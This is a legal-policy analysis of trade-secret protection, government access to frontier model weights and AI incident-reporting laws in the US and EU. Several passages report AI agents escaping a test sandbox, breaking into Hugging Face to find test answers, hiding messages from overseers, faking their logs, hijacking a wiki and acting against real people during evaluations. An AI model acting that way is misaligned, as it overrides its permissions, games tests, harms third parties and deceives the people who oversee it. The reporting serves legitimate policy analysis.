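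Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. The authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends the security and deletion duties to independent experts. The EU's founding treaty also binds officials to professional secrecy after they leave their jobs.

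If the Commission opens proceedings for a fine, its file may contain secrets from several companies, for example in a complaint from a business that builds products on the model. The company under investigation gets redacted copies of the documents cited in the findings. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and the Commission can withhold documents even from them in exceptional circumstances. If one of these people goes to work for the company or a competitor within three years, the Commission must be told and receive assurances that the person no longer has the documents.

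According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Article 78 favors secrecy over oversight because regulators must meet a strict test of necessity, while a company can often block disclosure merely by claiming confidentiality. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this in proceedings for a fine, where the Commission can require a company to justify each claim document by document and can treat unsupported claims as invalid. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the owner a week to object. The criticism still has some force outside such proceedings, where these detailed rules on challenging a claim do not apply.

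### What stops American officials from passing secrets on

A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secret without legal authority commits a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905. The employee faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. The Act covers a CAISI tester who emails a developer's weights to a friend, but it is less useful in several other situations.

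The Trade Secrets Act forbids only disclosures that are "not authorized by law", so another statute, or a regulation properly authorized by Congress, can permit them. The act applies mainly to federal officers and employees. Contractors who run tests for an agency, and trusted partners who get a model early, are generally bound only by their contracts. A developer cannot sue under the act, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* in 1979. It can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information, but only if it learns of the release in time.

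In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court called the Trade Secrets Act "not a guarantee of confidentiality to submitters of data", and held that without an express promise Monsanto could not reasonably have expected the agency to keep some of its data secret. A developer that lends weights to an agency therefore needs a written promise of confidentiality, even though the Act, a criminal statute, already binds the agency's staff. Suing the government afterward would be difficult because the Defend Trade Secrets Act exempts otherwise lawful government activity. Forced publication may, however, be a taking of property that requires compensation.

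Members of the public can also request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside government. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) arose after a newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in food stamps. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

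Frontier weights fit that description very well, so an agency could almost certainly refuse to release them. The Court left open whether the assurance of privacy is essential, which is another reason to get one in writing. The exemption is weaker for an agency's own work. If CAISI writes a report on a model's hacking skills, its conclusions do not come from the developer, so the exemption may protect only the passages that would reveal what the developer supplied. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency also has to foresee actual harm before withholding information, and courts have disagreed about what this requires for commercial secrets. An agency cannot use the exemption to refuse a request from Congress.

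The simplest protection is to give a government agency query access to the model without giving it the weights, so that it holds no copy that a journalist could request or an employee could leak.

### Protective orders in court

Disclosure is a harder problem in lawsuits, because the people who want to see a company's secrets are its opponents. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order that a trade secret not be revealed, or be revealed only in a specified way. These protective orders commonly let only outside lawyers and approved experts see the most sensitive material, and forbid them to use it for anything but the case. In trade-secret litigation, the Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets an owner explain under seal, before the court orders disclosure, why a secret needs protection.

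In a copyright suit that authors brought against OpenAI in San Francisco, the parties agreed in 2024 that the authors' representatives could inspect training data at an OpenAI office, on a secured computer without internet access. The data stayed in OpenAI's custody, and visitors had to sign confidentiality agreements and could not bring phones or cameras into the room.

In their lawsuit against OpenAI in New York, The New York Times and other newspapers searched the company's training data on two virtual machines that it had set up. Their lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours on the search by November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers did not allege that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspapers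 had requested. Leaving evidence with its owner protects the secret, but the other side then has to rely on its opponent's engineers, as happened here.

The newspapers also wanted to examine the models themselves. OpenAI proposed a protocol that would let an expert review its most confidential technical material in a secured room, and offered $15,000 worth of queries. The newspapers thought they needed about $800,000 worth at retail prices. The dispute was largely about cost, because a copyright plaintiff can learn a great deal by prompting a model to see whether it reproduces articles.

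A suit over stolen weights would require comparing the two companies' weight files. A court could appoint a neutral expert to do this on an isolated machine and report only how similar the files are, so that neither company sees the other's weights.

Protective orders sometimes fail. In litigation between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's law firm sent Samsung a report without fully redacting the terms of Apple's patent license with Nokia. The report circulated among Samsung employees, and in 2014 the court made the firm pay about $2 million in legal fees. Several terabytes of weights are harder to disclose by accident, but training recipes and system prompts are documents and could leak the same way. Judges also require stronger reasons to seal evidence at trial than to restrict access to it beforehand, because American trials are generally public.

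### The argument over state access

A developer cannot fully test whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because governments classify much of the knowledge needed to judge the answers. It also has a commercial interest in finding its own model safe. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. In its comments on the draft regulation, the Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the Commission's broad powers, arguing that evaluations should be rigorous and independent.

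These arguments support access more strongly than custody. Officials, like private evaluators, can run most tests of dangerous abilities without a copy of the weights. Direct access to weights helps with a smaller set of questions, such as whether a model has a hidden flaw, whether further training would bring out a dangerous skill, and whether the tested version is the one on sale. Officials can often investigate these on the developer's own machines. The European list of permitted access includes the hosting infrastructure, so the Commission could have its experts examine the weights there instead of obtaining a copy, though the regulation does not require it to do so.

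The most serious objection to government custody is that governments lose secrets too. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and attackers used one in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals and companies around the world. The NSA now decides which models the American framework covers. Each copy of the weights that a developer gives an agency would also be another target for states trying to steal them.

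Nolan reports that Britain's institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during testing, so these incidents are a reason to improve containment everywhere rather than to exclude governments.

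Developers also worry about competitors. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the 30-day window poses significant risks to intellectual property, and that trusted partners could gain an advantage by seeing the best models first. The Trade Secrets Act does not solve this problem, because most partners would be private companies. A developer can reasonably insist on signing separate NDAs with partners and giving them only query access.

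In Europe, the industry's main legal objection is that the Commission has taken more power than the act gave it. BSA, a software industry association, complained that the draft regulation's list, which covered weights, hosting infrastructure and system access, went considerably further than Article 92. CCIA Europe (2026), another trade group, asked for "significant improvements" to the draft. The final regulation kept the list but required access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. BSA's argument seems weak on weights, because Article 92 allows access to "the general-purpose AI model" and the weights are most of what a model is. It is stronger on hosting infrastructure, which the article does not mention, and on employee-level access. A company could raise these points in the EU's courts if the Commission used the power against it.

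American critics fear that voluntary access will become compulsory in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" in comments that Nolan quotes, and Ropes & Gray expects widely adopted voluntary terms to become a standard. Representative Lori Trahan objects to leaving oversight of frontier AI with the national security agencies and wants Congress to put it under a civilian agency. A formal power to compel access could protect a reluctant developer better than an informal request. The Commission must give a company written reasons, a deadline and a decision it can challenge in court, while an American developer that declines the voluntary framework has no comparable procedure if officials later pressure it.

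## What developers must report and what they may withhold

A government without access to a model depends on the developer to tell it when something goes wrong. California, New York and the European Union all require developers to report such incidents, but the two state laws cover very few thefts of weights. If a thief copied a frontier model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to tell either state. It would probably have to tell the EU's AI Office, and it might have to tell the public if its shares traded on an American exchange.

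### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

Under SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, developers must report any "critical safety incident". The act recognizes four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
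3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

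A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Every frontier developer has this duty, but the act penalizes only the large ones for failing to report.

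The office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after "strongly" considering any risk to trade secrets and security. The public cannot get the report through a records request. Even legislators' copies may have parts blacked out because a company calls them trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of incidents with the companies' names removed. So few companies train models this large that the office may struggle to describe an incident without revealing which company was involved.

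Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries would not usually reveal a theft, because they concern the developer's own use of its models.

From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories but gives developers only 72 hours to report. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, explains that the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer cannot gain time by delaying that decision. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies, and a developer that has called the police must still report to the state within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

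Reports in New York go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated companies' cybersecurity for almost a decade, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. As in California, the public cannot request the reports. But New York's officials have more freedom to share them with other agencies, because they may consider trade secrets when deciding whether to share, while California's officials are required to. New York's officials may also share the summaries about internal use, which California's sharing provision does not mention.

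The New York office can also make rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". California's agency has no comparable power. The New York office could demand fuller reports, and the wording may be broad enough to let it require reports of thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. A developer would probably argue that the legislature had already decided which thefts to cover. Both laws also face federal opposition. DWT notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider burdensome.

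### Serious incidents in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. Once a provider learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

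The five-day category includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary defines this term as access or transfer by the model itself or by an unauthorized actor, so the category also covers theft by humans.

The AI Office receives much more information than California does. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the provider's response. The provider must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then file a final report within 60 days. The final report must analyze the root cause, including the inputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. A provider may redact these reports only as far as other EU law requires, so commercial sensitivity alone does not justify a redaction. The AI Office must keep these reports confidential under Article 78 of the act.

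Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this to European data-protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but questions whether the principle will hold in practice.

A developer that wanted to keep a theft of weights quiet could argue that the definitions don't require it to report the theft. The code's glossary gives precedence to terms defined in the AI Act, and Article 3 of the act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. A theft with no further consequences fits only if losing exclusive possession of the weights is itself serious harm to property. It probably is, because weights are expensive to produce, and the drafters probably listed exfiltration because they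 wanted developers to report it.

### Material incidents at listed companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires companies with publicly traded shares in the United States to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, the company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing (Morrison Foerster, *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*).

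The four days begin when the company makes its decision. That may be well after the theft, but the company may not delay the decision unreasonably. The company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. The US attorney general can postpone the filing if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety, which is plausible for a model with strong hacking capabilities.

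These rules now apply to Anthropic, which went public on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A theft of Claude's weights would almost certainly be material, because the company's revenue depends on them. Google and Microsoft, which have been listed for decades, could more easily argue that losing one model's weights would not matter much to investors, because each has many other businesses. The theft of a retired model's weights might not be material at any of these companies, even if the model were still dangerous.

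A company that has not yet decided whether an incident is material can announce it voluntarily under another heading, Item 8.01. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of filings data, gives the example of Upbound Group, which in 2026 disclosed incidents it considered immaterial and promised to reassess them if the facts changed. River Financial Corp filed under Item 1.05 in June 2026 and amended its filing three times. Investors may therefore learn the details of a theft of weights over several filings.

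The rule may not last. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects responses to a petition asking it to rescind Item 1.05.

### The federal duty that President Trump revoked

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was in force for a little over a year. Under the Defense Production Act, it required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and digital measures protected them. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted.

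The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect this information regularly, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Although the order set no deadline for reporting a theft, it would have given officials a list of everyone who was supposed to hold a copy of the weights, which investigators could have used to start tracing a leak. The executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary framework in its place.

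### A theft that hurts nobody

Suppose an outsider breaks into a developer's servers and copies the weights of a model sold in the United States and Europe. The developer notices the next day. The thief has not used the model, and nobody has been hurt.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Can the public see it? | Must the developer report this theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for imminent danger | No, except in an anonymous yearly summary | No |
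| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief, with a 24-hour rule as well | Department of Financial Services, and a suitable authority for imminent danger | No, except in an anonymous yearly summary from 2028 | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Five days from awareness | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No | Probably |
| SEC's Item 1.05 | Four business days from finding the incident material | The SEC and investors | Yes | Yes, if the company is listed and the theft is material |
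| 2023 federal order, revoked in 2025 | Continuing reports, with no deadline for thefts | Federal government | No | Only to the extent that it changed what the company had to report about possession of the weights |

In California and New York, whether a developer must report a theft of weights depends on whether the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The California act's chapter on whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include thefts of weights that cause property damage or loss, but that definition does not control what a developer must report to the state.

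A private developer could therefore keep the theft secret from every American AI regulator. But SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a reporter asked whether anyone had ever stolen the developer's weights, a spokesperson who knew about the theft could decline to answer but could not safely deny it.

Suppose next that a criminal group uses the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The theft has now resulted in a death, so the developer has to report it in both states. But the developer has to find out first, and it can't monitor a copy on someone else's machines. Police investigating the attack may never learn which model the criminals used.

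Financial loss alone rarely triggers a report, and a fall in the developer's share price never does. If the thieves used the model to steal $400 million from banks, the developer would not have to report it to either state. A $1.2 billion theft could fall within the second category if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, because a catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use. The theft would probably not count if people directed each step and the model only advised them.

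The 24-hour rule has a similar problem. If the thief emailed the developer and threatened to use the model to make a biological weapon, the rule might not apply, even though most people would call that an imminent danger. Read literally, the rule covers only dangers posed by a "critical safety incident", and this theft is not yet such an incident because it has not injured anyone. A court might read the rule more generously, and a sensible developer would call the FBI at once, but a rule for emergencies should not leave room for this argument.

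If a model copied its own weights out of the developer's systems, the developer would have to report it in Europe within five days. In California and New York, the developer would have to report an escape that injured no one only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. An escape that used a permission someone had forgotten to remove might not meet that test.

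The theft might also happen at a cloud host. DWT explains that companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers, so the host would have no duty to report under the RAISE Act. The developer's reporting period would start when it learned of the theft, which makes the breach-notice clause in its hosting contract important. The SEC's rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so a listed developer could not ignore a theft from someone else's servers.

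### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 a real incident tested the definitions, although it involved no stolen weights. On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, they included the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

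California decided that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local (2026) reported. A spokesperson for the office added that the state never intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Three of the four categories clearly did not apply, because the breach caused no known injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars in damage. The fourth, on models that deceive their developers, is harder to judge. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find doubt about each of its elements.

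They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but in July the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that provided more evidence. Mission Local reports that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that there was deception. The California official had spoken before the investigation was published.

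SB 53's exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deceptive behavior, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The last element requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and this breach came nowhere near causing mass injury. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and OpenAI's models had done both. The fourth category also requires evidence of greater risk, not a billion dollars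 in damage. Whether OpenAI had to report is therefore less clear than the state's answer suggested. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the breach.

The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. SB 53 requires little more than a date and a summary, and OpenAI voluntarily published more than that. Arnold and Llerena list what remained unknown, including how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen warning signs, and how well it had secured the test.

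In Europe, the main difficulty was that the model chiefly responsible for the breach had, according to OpenAI, never been released. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy argues that the AI Act left no clear channel for reporting the breach. He explains that the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that the duty to report applies to providers of models already on it.

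This argument has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, and the code requires a report within five days when a signatory's model leads "directly or indirectly" to a serious cybersecurity breach. Second, the code's signatories, including OpenAI, promised to track and report serious incidents along "the entire model lifecycle", which its recitals say includes development before release. But the code is a way of complying with the act, and a company could argue that it cannot add duties that the act does not impose. The same gap would apply to the theft of unreleased weights, which may be a developer's most valuable.

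OpenAI did file a European report about a different incident. Its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving the report but would not disclose when OpenAI had sent it. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard. Outside researchers had found the agents, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known weeks before the company said anything publicly. No deadline clearly applied, because nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm.

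In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. According to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the breach of Hugging Face, but not a thief who copied OpenAI's own weights, because the victim would be OpenAI rather than a third party.

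Arnold and Llerena would go further and require developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control over it even when nobody is harmed. They argue mainly that reports are meant to inform officials, who will mostly learn what they have already read in the news if the law requires a report only after mass injury. To keep the burden low, they suggest a simple notice at first and a full account after the developer has dealt with the emergency. This seems right for stolen weights, because a developer can usually establish that someone copied the file long before it can find out what the thief did with it, and officials can help most in the early hours.

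### What a developer may redact

SB 53 lets developers redact parts of the transparency reports and frameworks it requires them to publish, where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. DWT describes the same rules in New York.

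A developer might, for example, explain in its framework that it encrypts its weights and requires two people to approve any copy, but omit where it stores the keys. A note could read: "One paragraph removed. It describes the storage of encryption keys and would help an attacker." Readers would learn what kind of information was missing and why. If the note read only "confidential," it would omit both, and the attorney general could argue that the document did not comply with the act.

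A transparency report must give the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. Developers would find it hard to justify redacting these, because customers can see them for themselves. Trade-secret claims are more plausible for the results of risk assessments, because a detailed account could reveal how the developer tests or trains its models, but the act requires only summaries of those results.

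The redaction rules apply to published documents. Incident reports and the quarterly summaries on internal use are entirely exempt from the California Public Records Act, whether or not they contain a trade secret. The legislature said that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a theft report secret while the developer is still looking for the thief, but the exemption has no end date, and the reason is much weaker two years later.

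### When forced publication takes property

If a legislature allowed no redactions, the government might have to compensate developers for the trade secrets they were forced to disclose. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protects trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides. A federal law let the agency use the data when it considered competitors' applications, and publish some of it.

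The Court asked whether Monsanto had reasonably expected the data to stay secret when it submitted them, and the answer depended on the date. Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed that the agency would not disclose them. Breaking that guarantee would be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted later, because it had applied for registration knowing that the agency could use and publish the data. It also had no claim for data submitted before 1972, because nobody had promised to keep them secret. Even where there was a taking, the Court would not block the law, because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

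By this reasoning, a law that made developers publish the weights of existing models would very probably be a taking. Publication would end the secret, and the developers had spent billions without warning that they would have to give it up. None of the American or European laws on frontier models requires this. A legislature might try to avoid paying compensation by making publication a condition of selling future models, as Congress had done with pesticides, but that might not work. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state their ingredient lists and let the state publish them, even though the companies could have avoided the law by not selling there.

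Under *Monsanto*, a company also cannot claim a taking of its trade secret when publication reveals that its product is harmful and customers stop buying it, because those lost profits do not come from losing an advantage over competitors. A developer that lost customers after the public learned its weights had been stolen would have similar difficulty claiming its lost profits as a taking.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

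The leading test of these ideas for AI is xAI's suit against California over Assembly Bill 2013, the training-data law. The law requires developers to describe, among other things, the sources and types of their data, whether copyright protects it, and whether it includes personal information. Unlike SB 53, it has no general exception for trade secrets. xAI sued in December 2025, just before the law took effect. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also claims that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and is too vague.

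On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he let xAI bring the suit because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but found its property claim too abstract. To succeed, xAI had to show that the particular information it would have to publish was a trade secret. Refusing a preliminary injunction does not finally decide whether the law is valid, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates the decision when it calls it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

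xAI's rivals have weakened its case by complying. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* argues that xAI must now explain why it cannot do the same. xAI could answer that its rivals may have different secrets, or may have written so generally that California will eventually object. The second answer helps California for now. If a general summary is enough, the law probably takes nothing of value. xAI's claim would become stronger if the state demanded a list of datasets and the proportions in which a developer mixed them.

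The law's timing could help xAI. The legislature passed the law in 2024 but applied it to systems released since January 2022, so some developers chose their data with no warning that they would have to describe it. Mondaq describes this point as worth watching. But in *Monsanto*, the company won only for the years when the government had promised secrecy, and California never promised xAI secrecy. xAI could reply that Monsanto needed a promise because it had given its data to the agency, whereas xAI had kept its data to itself.

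xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Supporters of the law filed briefs in July, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in the year. A victory for xAI would threaten SB 53 less than the training-data law, because developers can already redact trade secrets from what they publish under SB 53.

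### The case against secrecy claims

Supporters of disclosure think courts and legislatures already let companies keep too much information secret. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, argues in its brief against xAI that large technology companies control access to information about how their systems work and affect the public. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes transparency laws as a way to break up these "information monopolies". A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups also backed California in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). CalMatters calls trade-secret claims a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their models.

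An outsider cannot check such a claim without seeing the secret. Under SB 53 the developer decides what to black out, without needing an official's approval. It can also shorten its explanation of the redactions by arguing that a longer one would reveal too much. The five-year retention rule lets the attorney general compare the redacted and unredacted versions later, but only if something makes the office suspicious enough to investigate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

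The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much a company can control what outsiders learn even when it cooperates. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that this left open what OpenAI knew and when. Because the investigation was voluntary, OpenAI did not have to justify these limits by claiming trade secrets. The episode therefore supports giving officials power to investigate more than it supports the claim that companies abuse trade-secret law.

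Arnold and Llerena want officials to have that power, along with clear rules to keep what they find confidential. An official who could read the unredacted framework in private would not have to take the developer's word for its contents, and the developer would not have to reveal its security arrangements to potential thieves. SB 53 comes close to this by requiring developers to keep the unredacted text, but it does not assign anyone to read it.

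Much of what the public would want to know after a theft is not a trade secret. The date of the theft, the name of the model and the number of days the developer took to notice have little value to a competitor, and under *Monsanto* the embarrassment of publishing them is not a loss of property. By contrast, a map of the servers that hold the weights has commercial value and would help another thief.

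## When a confidentiality duty conflicts with a duty to report

A contract cannot release a company from a statutory duty, so a developer that must report an incident to New York has to do so even if it has promised a partner secrecy. Conflicts are harder to resolve where no statute requires a report. Neither California nor New York requires one for a theft of weights that hurts nobody, and their AI laws may not apply to an outside evaluator or a cloud host. In those cases, the terms of the NDA usually determine whether someone can disclose the incident, unless a whistleblower law protects that person.

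### When a statute overrides an NDA

American courts will not enforce a promise of secrecy if doing so would defeat an important public policy. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (10th Cir. 1972), the owners of an oil well had hired a surveying company to map the path of the hole, and the company had promised to keep the results confidential. It found that the well slanted under a neighbor's land and told the neighbor. The owners sued for breach of contract and lost, because the court would not help them hide what amounted to the theft of oil.

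Most NDAs avoid this kind of lawsuit by making an exception for disclosures that the law requires. Under a typical clause, a party that has to disclose something takes these steps:

1. It confirms that a law, regulation or court order compels the disclosure.
2. It warns the other party, if the law allows a warning.
3. It gives that party time to object in court or ask for confidential treatment.
4. It discloses only what the law requires.

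The third step can take longer than an AI reporting law allows. Suppose a developer has promised its cloud host ten business days' notice before disclosing anything about the host's security, and someone then uses weights stolen from the host in an attack that kills a person. Ten business days are normally 14 calendar days, which would leave the developer one day before California's 15-day deadline. New York will allow only 72 hours, and both states allow 24 hours in some emergencies. The developer should report on time and warn the host at once. A court would be very unlikely to award the host damages for reporting before the notice period ended, but a clause requiring notice only "where practicable" would have avoided the dispute.

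The usual exception for disclosures required by law does not cover voluntary reports. In SB 53, the California Legislature encouraged but did not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models too small to count as frontier models. A developer that makes such a report could breach its NDA with the customer whose system the model damaged. A developer could also breach an NDA with its host by telling the FBI about a theft that caused no harm, if the report revealed the host's confidential security arrangements.

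Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have a better argument that the law requires their reports. Article 55 of the AI Act imposes the duty to report serious incidents, and the code mainly adds deadlines and detail, though a partner might call the reports voluntary because the code is voluntary. The argument is weakest when weights are stolen with no further consequences, because the theft may not meet the act's definition of a serious incident.

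An NDA's exception for disclosures "required by law" may also leave unclear which country's law counts. If the exception mentions only American law, it may not cover an order from the European Commission, and the company would have to choose between breaching the contract and risking a fine. Foreign law can also forbid a disclosure. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a French law of this type did not remove an American court's power to order a company to produce evidence. Judges are supposed to weigh both countries' interests, but a company that obeys one country can still face penalties in the other.

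### Partners' secrets and federal contracts

SB 53's grounds for redaction include a developer's own trade secrets and compliance with federal or state law, but not a promise to a partner. For example, a chipmaker might lend a developer an unreleased chip on condition that it keep the chip's design and existence secret. If the developer's risk assessment discussed a flaw in the design, the developer could probably redact that passage, because the design is a trade secret and disclosing it without consent would normally violate federal law. But if the trade press has already reported the chip's existence, only the contract protects that fact. The developer could argue that redacting it counts as complying with state law because state law enforces contracts, but then any company could escape the act by signing an NDA.

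Conflicts between confidentiality and reporting duties should be rare, because the act mostly requires summaries. For instance, a developer must summarize how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the act does not expressly require it to name them. The act does not include foreign law among the permitted grounds for redaction, so a European confidentiality rule would not by itself justify a redaction in California.

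The only contracts SB 53 gives way to are those between a federal government entity and a frontier developer, and only to the extent that the act "strictly conflicts" with them. For example, a defense agency's contract might forbid a developer to tell outsiders about security incidents involving a model built for the agency. If someone stole that model's weights and used them to kill, the developer could not obey both the contract and the act, and the contract would prevail.

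The word "strictly" should keep this exception narrow. If the contract permits disclosures required by law, the developer can comply with both the contract and the act, so it has to report. But the exception applies to the whole act, including its protections for whistleblowers. An agency and a developer could also widen it by agreeing to stricter secrecy in a contract that the public never sees.

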